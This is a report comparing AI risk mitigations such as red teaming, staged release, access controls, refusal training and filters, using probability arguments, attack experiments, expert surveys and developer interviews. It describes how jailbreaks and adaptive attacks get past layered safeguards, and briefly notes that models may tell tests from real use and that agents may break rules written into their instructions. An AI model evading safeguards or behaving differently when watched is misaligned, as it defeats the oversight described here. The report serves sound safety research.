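# AI risk mitigations compared: evidence, cost and fit for red teaming, staged release and access controls

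## The measures compared and what it means for one to work

AI risk mitigations are measures meant to make harm from an AI model less likely or less severe. They include attacking a model before its release to find its faults, releasing it in steps, restricting who may use it, training it to refuse harmful requests, and filtering what users send and what the model returns. For the public, a measure works if it reduces harm. Most of the available figures concern something narrower, such as how often an attack gets past a filter, and this is much of the reason the measures are hard to compare.

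### From training to users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes how general-purpose models are usually developed and released. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Pre-training then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, so that it learns patterns from these data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, for example to make the kinds of answers that people rate highly more likely. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and content filters, to make a system that people can use.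 GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. After launch, the developer monitors the system's behaviour and updates it.

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so many firms build on a model that another company has trained. For example, a retailer that builds a customer service chatbot this way decides who may use it, what it may do and which filters it has, but takes no part in the original training. A small developer, meaning a firm or group with few staff and no dedicated safety team, may train its own model, adapt an existing one or only build on one, and that choice determines which measures it can use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that filters and user monitoring may also suit firms that configure other companies' models.

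Developers also choose how people reach a model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and people use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The provider can monitor use, close accounts and roll out a repair to every user at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can study it closely, adapt it to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own machines. They can also strip out its protections, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor make anyone install a corrected version. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, which hinders casual misuse but doesn't stop a person who already has a copy. As a middle option, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) without handing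 over the weights.

### Finding faults, limiting exposure, blocking misuse

Red teaming, bug bounties and audits are ways to find faults. In red teaming, people or programs attack a model or its protections to find weaknesses. It is external when people outside the developer do it. Red teams often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works for many kinds of forbidden request. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. A bug bounty is a reward for finding and reporting a fault. An audit is a formal review, by insiders or an outside party, of how a model performs or whether an organisation follows its policies and the relevant standards.

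Staged release and access controls limit exposure. In a staged release, a developer first releases a model to a few users, or releases weaker versions of it, and widens access as evidence comes in. The Frontier Model Forum describes one possible sequence that starts with a small group of partners under strict monitoring agreements, then adds verified commercial customers, then academics with suitable credentials, and finally the public. An access control is a rule or technical barrier that determines who may use a model and which functions they get. Examples are identity checks, account closures and limits on fine-tuning. Access controls can also loosen restrictions for some users. For example, a provider can give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely than the public one.

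Refusal training and filters are safeguards, which in this report means technical barriers to misuse. In refusal training, the developer collects examples of requests that the model should decline and trains it to imitate refusals of them. A filter runs alongside the model and checks inputs, outputs or both. It may be a second language model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, which uses extra computing power and adds some delay. Either safeguard can cause a false refusal, in which the system blocks a harmless request, such as an ordinary medical question. Developers usually combine several measures, a practice called defence in depth, in the hope that one will stop what another misses.

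Red teaming, unlike the other measures, lowers risk only once the developer repairs the faults it finds or withholds the model. A filter, for example, lowers risk whenever it stops a dangerous request. Classifications differ on whether red teaming counts as a mitigation. Bengio and colleagues list it under risk analysis and put access controls and staged release under mitigation. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" and includes red teaming. Red teaming fits that definition only when somebody acts on the results.

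### One fault, followed to the end

A model might refuse to explain how to make a bomb from household materials when asked in English, but answer when asked in Swahili. Bengio and colleagues use this example to illustrate jailbreaks in languages that are scarce in training data, though they add that many leading models now resist most known tricks. Five things have to happen before finding such a fault prevents any harm.

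Before a harmful answer in Swahili can be fixed, somebody has to find it and report it to a person who can act. A red team with no Swahili speaker and no translation tool would probably miss it, so a clean result from that team would be no evidence that the model is safe in Swahili. A paid tester has a contact at the company, but an ordinary user who comes across the answer may not, and a malicious user won't report it.

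Next the developer has to fix the fault. It could train the model on Swahili refusals, add a filter that covers more languages, or delay the release. It could also decide that the fault does not justify a delay, since firms that wait for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals. The fix then has to keep working when attackers switch to another language, a cipher, or a series of innocent-looking questions that add up to the forbidden one. A fix that is too broad stops Swahili-speaking chemistry students from getting help with their coursework. If the model is open-weight, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away.

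Finally, a lasting fix prevents harm only if someone would otherwise have used the answer to hurt people. It makes no difference if that person would have found the instructions elsewhere, lacked the materials or given up. Losses at each step also compound. If each of the first four steps succeeded for 80% of the faults that reached it, only 41% of all faults would get a lasting fix, and the effect on harm would still be unknown.

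### Which links researchers measure

Most of the numbers concern the fourth link, whether a safeguard holds under attack. The usual statistic is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that defeat a safeguard, or the share of attackers who defeat it within a fixed number of attempts. These two versions can differ widely for the same system. The second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, so a success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also given.

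The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of single safeguards and tests of the whole system. For a single filter, testers can measure recall (the share of harmful requests it catches) and precision (the share of blocked requests that were harmful). Tests of the whole system are closer to real use and can expose weaknesses that appear only when the parts interact. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to use such results to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. These estimates also require assumptions about who would attack, how often and with what skill, which attack tests do not provide.

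The other links are harder to observe. Nobody knows how many faults a model contains, so a count of the faults a red team found doesn't show what share it caught. Reporting and repair happen inside companies, which vary widely in how much they disclose. Measuring averted harm requires knowing how much harm occurred, for which records are patchy, and how much would have occurred without the measure, which can never be observed directly. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage of real-world evidence partly to developers replacing models so quickly that evaluators struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or gather systematic data, while attackers keep changing their methods.

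### Marginal risk

The last link depends on what people could do without the model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a new open-weight model explains bomb-making no better than older models that anyone can download, its marginal risk in that respect is close to zero, and a filter on it would avert almost no harm even if it performed well in tests.

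Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one approach to judging open-weight releases, and some companies state their risk tolerance in these terms. The weakness of this approach is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If five models in a row each increased the existing risk by 2%, a developer that looked only at the increments could approve every release without alarm, even though the total risk would have grown by a little over 10%.

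The same reasoning applies to safeguards on hosted models, which lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model is available without them. Bengio and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. A safeguard that covers that gap can still be worth having if defenders use the time. The adaptation buffer is the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers getting it cheaply. During it, software firms can patch their products, for example, or laboratories can tighten the screening of DNA orders.

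### One name for different activities

Loose vocabulary also makes the measures harder to compare. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. They sorted these into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, transparency and accountability) with 23 subcategories. Sixteen entries, including "avoiding hype", fitted none of the categories. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, gives examples for each subcategory, which show where the measures described above belong.

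| Measure | Subcategory | Entries (of 831) | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, bug bounties, audits | Testing & Auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Access for outside testers | Third-Party System Access | 19 | 7 |
| Staged release | Staged Deployment | 8 | 5 |
| Access controls | Access Management | 23 | 7 |
| Training on human feedback, including refusals | Model Alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Filters on inputs and outputs, training against attacks | Model Safety Engineering | 38 | 7 |
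| Detection and labelling of AI-generated content | Content Safety Controls | 22 | 6 |

Testing is the largest subcategory in the taxonomy by Saeri and colleagues, and staged deployment ties for the smallest. These counts show what frameworks recommend and in how much detail. Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency need not reflect importance or adoption, and their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how the measures interact.

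They also found that documents use "red teaming" for work that differs in who does it, what they do and how it reduces risk. A developer that reports red teaming might have asked a few employees to type hostile prompts for an afternoon, hired biologists to probe for weapons knowledge, or run an automated attack program overnight. Evidence that one of these methods finds serious faults does not show that the others do. A useful report of red teaming therefore names the testers, the access they had, the time they spent and the kind of harm they looked for.

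### What the evidence can show

Bengio and colleagues, who covered research published before December 2025, conclude that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited", which they blame on a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They call for more research on how robust mitigations are in practice for different users and organisations, including small and medium-sized enterprises. The frameworks that Saeri and colleagues collected are similarly skewed towards organisations that develop or deploy the most capable models. Limited evidence does not mean that the measures fail. Bengio and colleagues call content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, although they note that some attacks defeat the filters.

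Without direct measurements of harm, a comparison has to rely on several weaker kinds of evidence. Probability arguments show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much protection a second filter adds if it fails independently of the first. They can expose a mistaken intuition, but they cannot establish that two actual filters fail independently. Expert surveys cover measures that nobody has tested, but they record informed belief, which may rest on little evidence. In one 2023 survey that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, a practice that frameworks widely recommend.

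Attack experiments allow the cleanest comparisons, because researchers can run the same attacks against a model with and without a safeguard. The results hold only for the attacks and models tested, which soon become outdated. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so they may behave differently after the experiment. Researchers studying red teaming can trace a fault from discovery to repair when a developer shares its records, but developers choose which records to share, and the records don't include faults that everyone missed.

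Case histories of releases cover real users and decisions. They lack a comparison, because no one can release the same model in two ways under the same conditions, and a launch with few incidents may be due more to a harmless model than to a careful schedule. Observation of deployed systems, through usage logs, closed accounts and incident reports, comes closest to measuring actual harm. However, it captures only the misuse that somebody detects, and the provider usually holds the data. Developers have no usage logs for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

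## What probability says about testing, layers and gradual release

The arithmetic behind testing, layering and gradual release is short, and most of the disagreement is over the assumptions.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a fraction r of conversations, and the developer tests n conversations picked at random. The chance of finding no harmful answers is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance drops to 5% when rn reaches about 3. If r were higher than 3/n, the developer would have a less than 5% chance of finding no harmful answers, so when a test finds none, statisticians take 3/n as a 95% upper bound on r.

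After 10,000 clean test conversations, the upper bound on the fault rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that allows up to 300 faults daily, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. Bringing the bound down to one fault a day would take three million clean conversations. Ordinary test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

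The bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Attackers choose their inputs, so a clean run on ordinary conversations is almost no evidence of how the model handles attacks. The tests must be independent too. If a developer generated 10,000 conversations from 100 templates, and every conversation from a template turned out the same way, they would count as only 100 tests, and the bound would be 3% instead of 0.03%.

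Finally, somebody has to recognise a fault when it occurs. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) had a person label 618 model responses, most of which had given an automated grader trouble. The automated labels caught only 69% of the responses that the person judged harmful. A test that caught the same share of faults would raise the bound from 300 a day to about 435, although the grader would probably catch a larger share among easier responses.

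### Repeated attempts

If an attack works with probability p on each try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once within ten tries 40% of the time, and within fifty tries 92% of the time.

This formula assumes that p is the same for every request and every try. If 5% of forbidden requests always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would still be 5% per try, but trying each request ten times would succeed on no more requests than trying each once. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. A provider can limit k by closing accounts after repeated refusals, but a person running an open-weight model at home can keep trying indefinitely.

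Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 answers to each with the usual randomness switched on. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test and to 74.0% at least once in the second. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 1.6% and 63.9%, so two models that looked equally safe on one try differed after many. If every request had a 1.6% chance of a harmful answer on each try, practically all of them would have produced one within 10,000 tries. Many never did, which shows that the chance varies greatly between requests.

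The wording of a request also affects the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A developer that tests one phrasing once can easily miss this risk.

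### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

The 3/n bound uses only whether each test passed or failed. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also use how close each test came to failing. For each test request, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that exact request. Most of these probabilities are tiny. The danger comes mainly from the few highest, and larger batches of requests contain higher ones.

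They find that this growth often follows a pattern in which the score −log(−log p) for the worst requests, where p is the elicitation probability, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 and about 2% for the worst of 100,000, so the developer gets a warning before it has seen any harmful answers.

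To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a risky launch look safe. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

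A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% would be within it if the true figure were 0.2% or 20%. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would go far beyond what Jones and colleagues checked. They also drew test and deployment requests from the same source and assumed that attackers don't adapt. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

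Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original with no harmful answers would only have put the rate below 0.6%. The method needs access to the model's weights and an automated judge of what counts as harmful, so an outside tester with only API access could not use it in this form.

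### Layers that fail together

The case for defence in depth is that miss rates multiply when layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this rule and includes the comment that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the same attacks beat every layer, the combined miss rate is 10% and two of the layers add nothing.

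Safety engineers often picture layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the picture to AI safety and asks whether different techniques share the same holes. For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula for the combined miss rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

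Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for layers with equal miss rates, 1 if they always coincide. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate is 1% at a correlation of 0, 1.9% at 0.1 and 5.5% at 0.5. A correlation of only 0.1 therefore nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through. The second layer still helps, but much less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

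Building systems separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem.

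AI safeguards can also miss the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often automated checks missed 560 dangerous actions by AI agents, which are programs that use tools on a person's behalf. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%. When one of these models was paired with a list of fixed text-matching rules, both missed 1.3%, which is close to the rate expected if their misses were independent. However, nobody was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that it doesn't match them.

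Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who adapted to each safeguard. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small, weakly protected model from 2023. Without any added safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful requests. With one of six safeguards in place, it succeeded on 65% to 75%. Multiplying the six rates would predict about 14% for the whole stack. A more careful prediction is 47%, the share of requests on which all six safeguards had failed when tested individually. When they attacked the assembled stack, they succeeded on 57%. The 14% figure is far too low because five of the six safeguards had barely changed the model's vulnerability, so multiplying the rates repeatedly counts the model's own few refusals. A developer therefore has to attack the whole system to learn how well it resists attack. These rates may not carry over to current models.

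Extra layers also add false refusals, because any one layer can block a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. When each safeguard ran alone, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. The full stack refused 83, because some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions in ways that triggered new refusals.

### What a gradual release can reveal

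Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A first stage with 10,000 conversations a day would have 140,000 conversations in two weeks, with 1.4 faults on average. The chance of at least one fault in that time is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75%. A full release with 10 million conversations a day would have an average of 100 faults a day.

| Conversations a day | Average faults in 14 days | Chance of at least one | Further cases during a 3-day repair |
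|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 75% | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 14 | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 10 million | 1,400 | practically 100% | 300 |

A small stage reduces harm because repair takes time. In the last column, 300 further cases occur during a three-day repair at full scale, and fewer than one in the first stage. If the developer could spot and repair the fault the moment it first occurred, the pace of release would make no difference, because the fault would be repaired after one case either way.

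The fault still has a 25% chance of not appearing in those two weeks. Waiting a month would cut this to 5%. A fault that occurs in one of a million conversations has only a 13% chance of appearing in two weeks, but would still cause ten cases a day after full release. A developer can shorten the wait by moving to 100,000 conversations a day once the first stage shows no problems, since each case at that stage still does little harm. Very rare faults will get through any practical sequence of stages, so the developer also needs to monitor the system after full release.

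These figures assume that early users behave like later ones. A provider that starts with trusted business partners has picked people with little reason to ask for weapons instructions. Their conversations may reveal ordinary errors but hardly any misuse.

The calculation also assumes that the developer sees every fault. A user who gets dangerous instructions and acts on them weeks later leaves no complaint in the provider's records. If staff notice one fault in ten, the chance of catching the example fault within two weeks falls from 75% to 13%. If staff find no faults in the first stage, the reason may be that they weren't looking for the right thing.

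Gradual release also depends on being able to fix the faults it reveals, and nobody can recall published weights. A developer could publish a weaker open-weight model first and learn from its use. Those lessons would help with the next model, but existing copies of the first would keep their faults. For open-weight models, most of the benefit of gradual release therefore has to come before publication, for example from a period of hosted access.

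### Whether firms would pay for it

Larger tests, extra layers and slower releases cost money, and companies decide how much to spend on them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses game theory to work out how much safety work profit-seeking companies would choose to do. In the game, one provider supplies a language model to several identical firms, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots, which compete for customers. The provider decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each firm over fees. Each firm then decides how much safety data to add and, after that, how much to sell.

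A firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/D^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how expensive accidents are, D is the effective amount of safety data, and β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents. The provider's data helps every firm, though less than data a firm collects for its own task. Only the firms are penalized for accidents, through fines or lost reputation.

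Tsoy finds that competition makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put the firms' safety data about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit. That is still about 3% below the level that maximises profit and consumer benefit together.

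The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. If it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription and has data that transfer only moderately well to the firms' tasks, it may collect a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Each firm then pays to make up the difference, although the provider could have done the work once for all of them.

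In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers total investment, but it can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with a single firm and a different cost formula, weak regulation could backfire, so the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability can raise safety investment, or lower it by making the business less profitable.

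Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement, and the main results assume that firms are alike and that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business. The welfare measure omits direct harm to consumers. An appendix adds it, but this doesn't always raise the best level of safety investment, because safer products sell more and wider use can bring more accidents. These limits make the model more relevant to a chatbot that gives bad cancellation advice than to one that helps build a weapon, where most of the damage would fall on people outside the market. The model also has no launch date, so it can't show whether a company that delays a release for further testing would lose customers to a faster rival.

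## What experts and developers believe works

Some measures have no miss rate to put into a formula. Nobody can test an incident-reporting rule against 10,000 prompts, for example, or count the attacks a whistleblower policy stops. Much of the available evidence on such measures is what specialists and developers tell researchers.

### How 76 specialists rated 27 measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 of the 303 specialists it invited. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Respondents rated 27 measures against four risks taken from the European Union's AI Act, stating how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk if providers of large general-purpose models adopted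 it. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible".

Incident reporting, in which developers disclose accidents, near misses and security threats to the parties concerned, drew the most agreement, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Risk assessments before deployment drew 70% to 86%, third-party audits 62% to 87%, and input and output filtering 51% to 84%. The table gives the percentage of all 76 respondents who agreed somewhat or strongly.

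| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 |
| Input and output filtering | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 |
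| Identity checks on customers | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 |
| Staged release | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 |
| Bug bounties | 57 | 41 | 64 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning restrictions | 46 | 51 | 61 | 53 |
| Harmlessness training | 37 | 37 | 46 | 51 |

Support for a measure often depended on the risk. Identity checks drew 70% agreement for CBRN risks and 39% for bias, probably because they can keep out someone planning a poisoning but don't stop a model from treating job applicants unfairly. Restricting a model's capabilities, which is not in the table, drew 75% agreement for CBRN risks and 33% for bias.

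Respondents also gave different ratings to two safeguards that developers usually use together. For CBRN risks, 84% agreed that filters would help, but only 46% said the same about harmlessness training, the item on the list closest to refusal training. Red teaming was not listed under that name, but many respondents commented that audits should include it.

The totals don't show how strongly people agreed. For CBRN risks, 58% strongly agreed that incident reporting would help, compared with 32% for staged release. Some specialists who didn't agree with a measure were neutral or unsure rather than opposed. For fine-tuning restrictions, 46% agreed that they would protect critical sectors, 24% were neutral, and the remaining 30% included people who answered that they didn't know.

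Uuk and colleagues then asked each respondent to choose the ten measures that would together reduce risk most. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits. Bans on high-stakes applications ranked higher in these lists than in the individual ratings, while access for vetted researchers ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that respondents see such bans as more effective alongside other measures. Another possibility is that respondents chose measures to cover different kinds of risk, in which case the lists are weak evidence of how measures interact.

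Uuk and colleagues drew up eight priorities from the two sets of answers. Filtering is the only one that directly blocks misuse. The others, such as whistleblower protections and limits that would halt development, mostly concern finding problems, reporting them and deciding who must act. Staged release, identity checks, bug bounties and fine-tuning restrictions are not among the eight.

### An earlier survey with almost no disagreement

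*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. It asked whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, should do. Of 92 people contacted, 51 replied. 98% of them agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, get third-party audits, conduct red teaming and restrict how people use their models.

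An agreement rate of 98% means that 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. This result doesn't help a developer that can afford only one or two of these practices choose between them, because they all received equal support. People can also support a practice without expecting much from it. An expert who thinks red teaming catches one serious fault in twenty might still say that every large company should do it.

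The lower figures for audits in 2024 do not show that experts had lost faith in audits. Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, while Uuk and colleagues asked a different group of people whether a measure would reduce a particular risk. The second question is closer to what a developer needs to know, and it produced more disagreement.

### What 91% agreement means

The 91% figure for incident reporting is the share of respondents who expected it to reduce risk effectively. They did not say how large a reduction they expected, so someone who expected risk to fall by a tenth and someone who expected it to fall by nine-tenths could have given the same answer. A measure that everyone expects to help slightly would therefore score higher than one that two-thirds expect to help greatly.

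Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This lets people judge an idea without guessing how badly a company might carry it out, but a developer choosing measures has to take execution into account. The assumption also favours measures such as reports and audits, which reduce harm only if somebody acts on them, over measures such as filters, which can stop a request without a regulator. Most of the highest-rated measures are closer to reports and audits, so their scores would probably fall the most without the assumption.

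Incident reporting has since become a legal duty in the EU for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it may not yet be well executed. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Act's main enforcer. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is legally unclear which incidents the duty covers.

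"Feasible" had a narrow meaning too. At least 91% of respondents considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. They were supposed to answer "not feasible" if scientific or technical understanding was too weak to implement a measure robustly. An audit that would use up a start-up's entire budget is feasible in this sense, so the figure doesn't show which measures a small developer can afford.

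Only six participants came from industry, the group most likely to know about such obstacles. Industry specialists made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who took part. These figures imply that about 12% of the invited industry specialists responded, compared with 27% of the academics and 29% of those at non-profits. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results towards theoretical or cautious views. They found some participants through peers and professional networks, and three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. These limitations don't make the answers wrong, but a panel of company engineers might have ranked the measures differently.

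All respondents rated all four risks, but only 12 of the 76 were CBRN specialists, so the 87% agreement on audits for CBRN risks comes mostly from people who work in other fields. Even if the 76 had been a random sample of experts, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The gap between filters and harmlessness training is too wide for sampling error to explain, but another panel could easily rank staged release, bug bounties and identity checks in a different order.

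Agreement is also weaker evidence when people share their sources. If most respondents formed their view of audits from the same few papers, 60 votes in favour may add little to the evidence in those papers. Experts can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

### What developers say they do

Interviews with developers give the views of people inside companies who have to build and maintain the measures. Between June and August 2024, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in 12 European countries about privacy for *We are not Future-ready* (2025). Fourteen worked directly on AI systems and 11 built AI features into other products. The developers ranked five categories of privacy risk by urgency and discussed a list of 18 protective measures. Afterwards, they were asked to record whether they had heard of, considered or used each measure.

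The developers knew about most of the measures but had adopted few beyond some established ones, such as anonymisation, which removes details that identify people. They disagreed about which risks were most urgent. Many felt unprepared for future privacy problems, partly because they could not predict how people would use their models and partly because they found the regulations unclear.

Klymenko and colleagues sent participants the interview questions in advance, which may have made them seem better informed than they were. People also tend to describe their own work favourably, so the low adoption they admitted to is the more believable part of the result. Developers may skip a measure that works because it takes too much computing power or makes the product worse, so low adoption does not show that the unused measures fail. Klymenko and colleagues note that earlier research had found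 both problems with privacy technologies.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM, each from a different product team. Each participant chose a risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes and consequences, marking the controls that addressed each. A common approach was to make the product less agentic. Fifteen participants described limiting its freedom to adapt, for example by replacing an agent that chose its own steps with a fixed workflow. Eight restricted its tools and surroundings, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier or narrower goals.

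These restrictions have a clear advantage over a filter, which has to recognise a dangerous action before it can block it. An agent with no access to a delete function cannot delete anything, however the request is worded. But the restriction has to be built into the software. Developers often wrote rules into the agent's instructions, and eight participants worried that agents would break them, with one remarking that such constraints "are not really constraints".

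Twelve participants described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work of adding and updating controls. Fifteen said they had limited control over risks that were in components other teams had built or that they saw as someone else's job. One team had to work around a vulnerability in a tool because the team that owned the tool did not prioritize fixing it.

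Developers also had trouble finding out whether their controls worked. Ten struggled to assess risks, often because no one had a reliable set of right and wrong answers for a specialised task. Seventeen worried that their controls behaved inconsistently. Many used a second language model to check the first, which one participant called "another point of failure". Developers' choices therefore reflect what a team could build and justify to its managers, and are only indirect evidence of what prevents harm.

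The participants prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, users' trust, legal compliance or relations with clients. Tsoy's model would predict this, since firms in it invest in safety to avoid costs that fall on them. The participants gave less attention to wider harms such as job losses, so an interview study like this is a poor guide to measures against those harms.

Lee and colleagues counted how many participants raised each theme in conversation, so a developer who didn't mention human approval may still have used it. They studied only one company, IBM, and recruited people who had already dealt with these risks. IBM had an internal AI ethics board and its own governance software at the time, so a firm with neither would probably find the same work harder.

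### Judgement where no trial exists

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for asking experts, because some mitigations are hard to test directly. A trial of incident reporting, for example, would need a group of developers that had to report, a similar group that did not, and enough serious accidents in both to compare. Few companies train the most capable models, and the worst accidents are so rare that the trial might run for decades without a result.

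Regulators cannot wait that long. When Uuk and colleagues published their survey, the EU had until May 2025 to write guidance for providers of general-purpose models. Without the specialists' advice, officials would still have had to rely on someone's judgement, perhaps their own or that of the companies they were about to regulate. A published survey at least lets outsiders see who gave the advice and on what assumptions.

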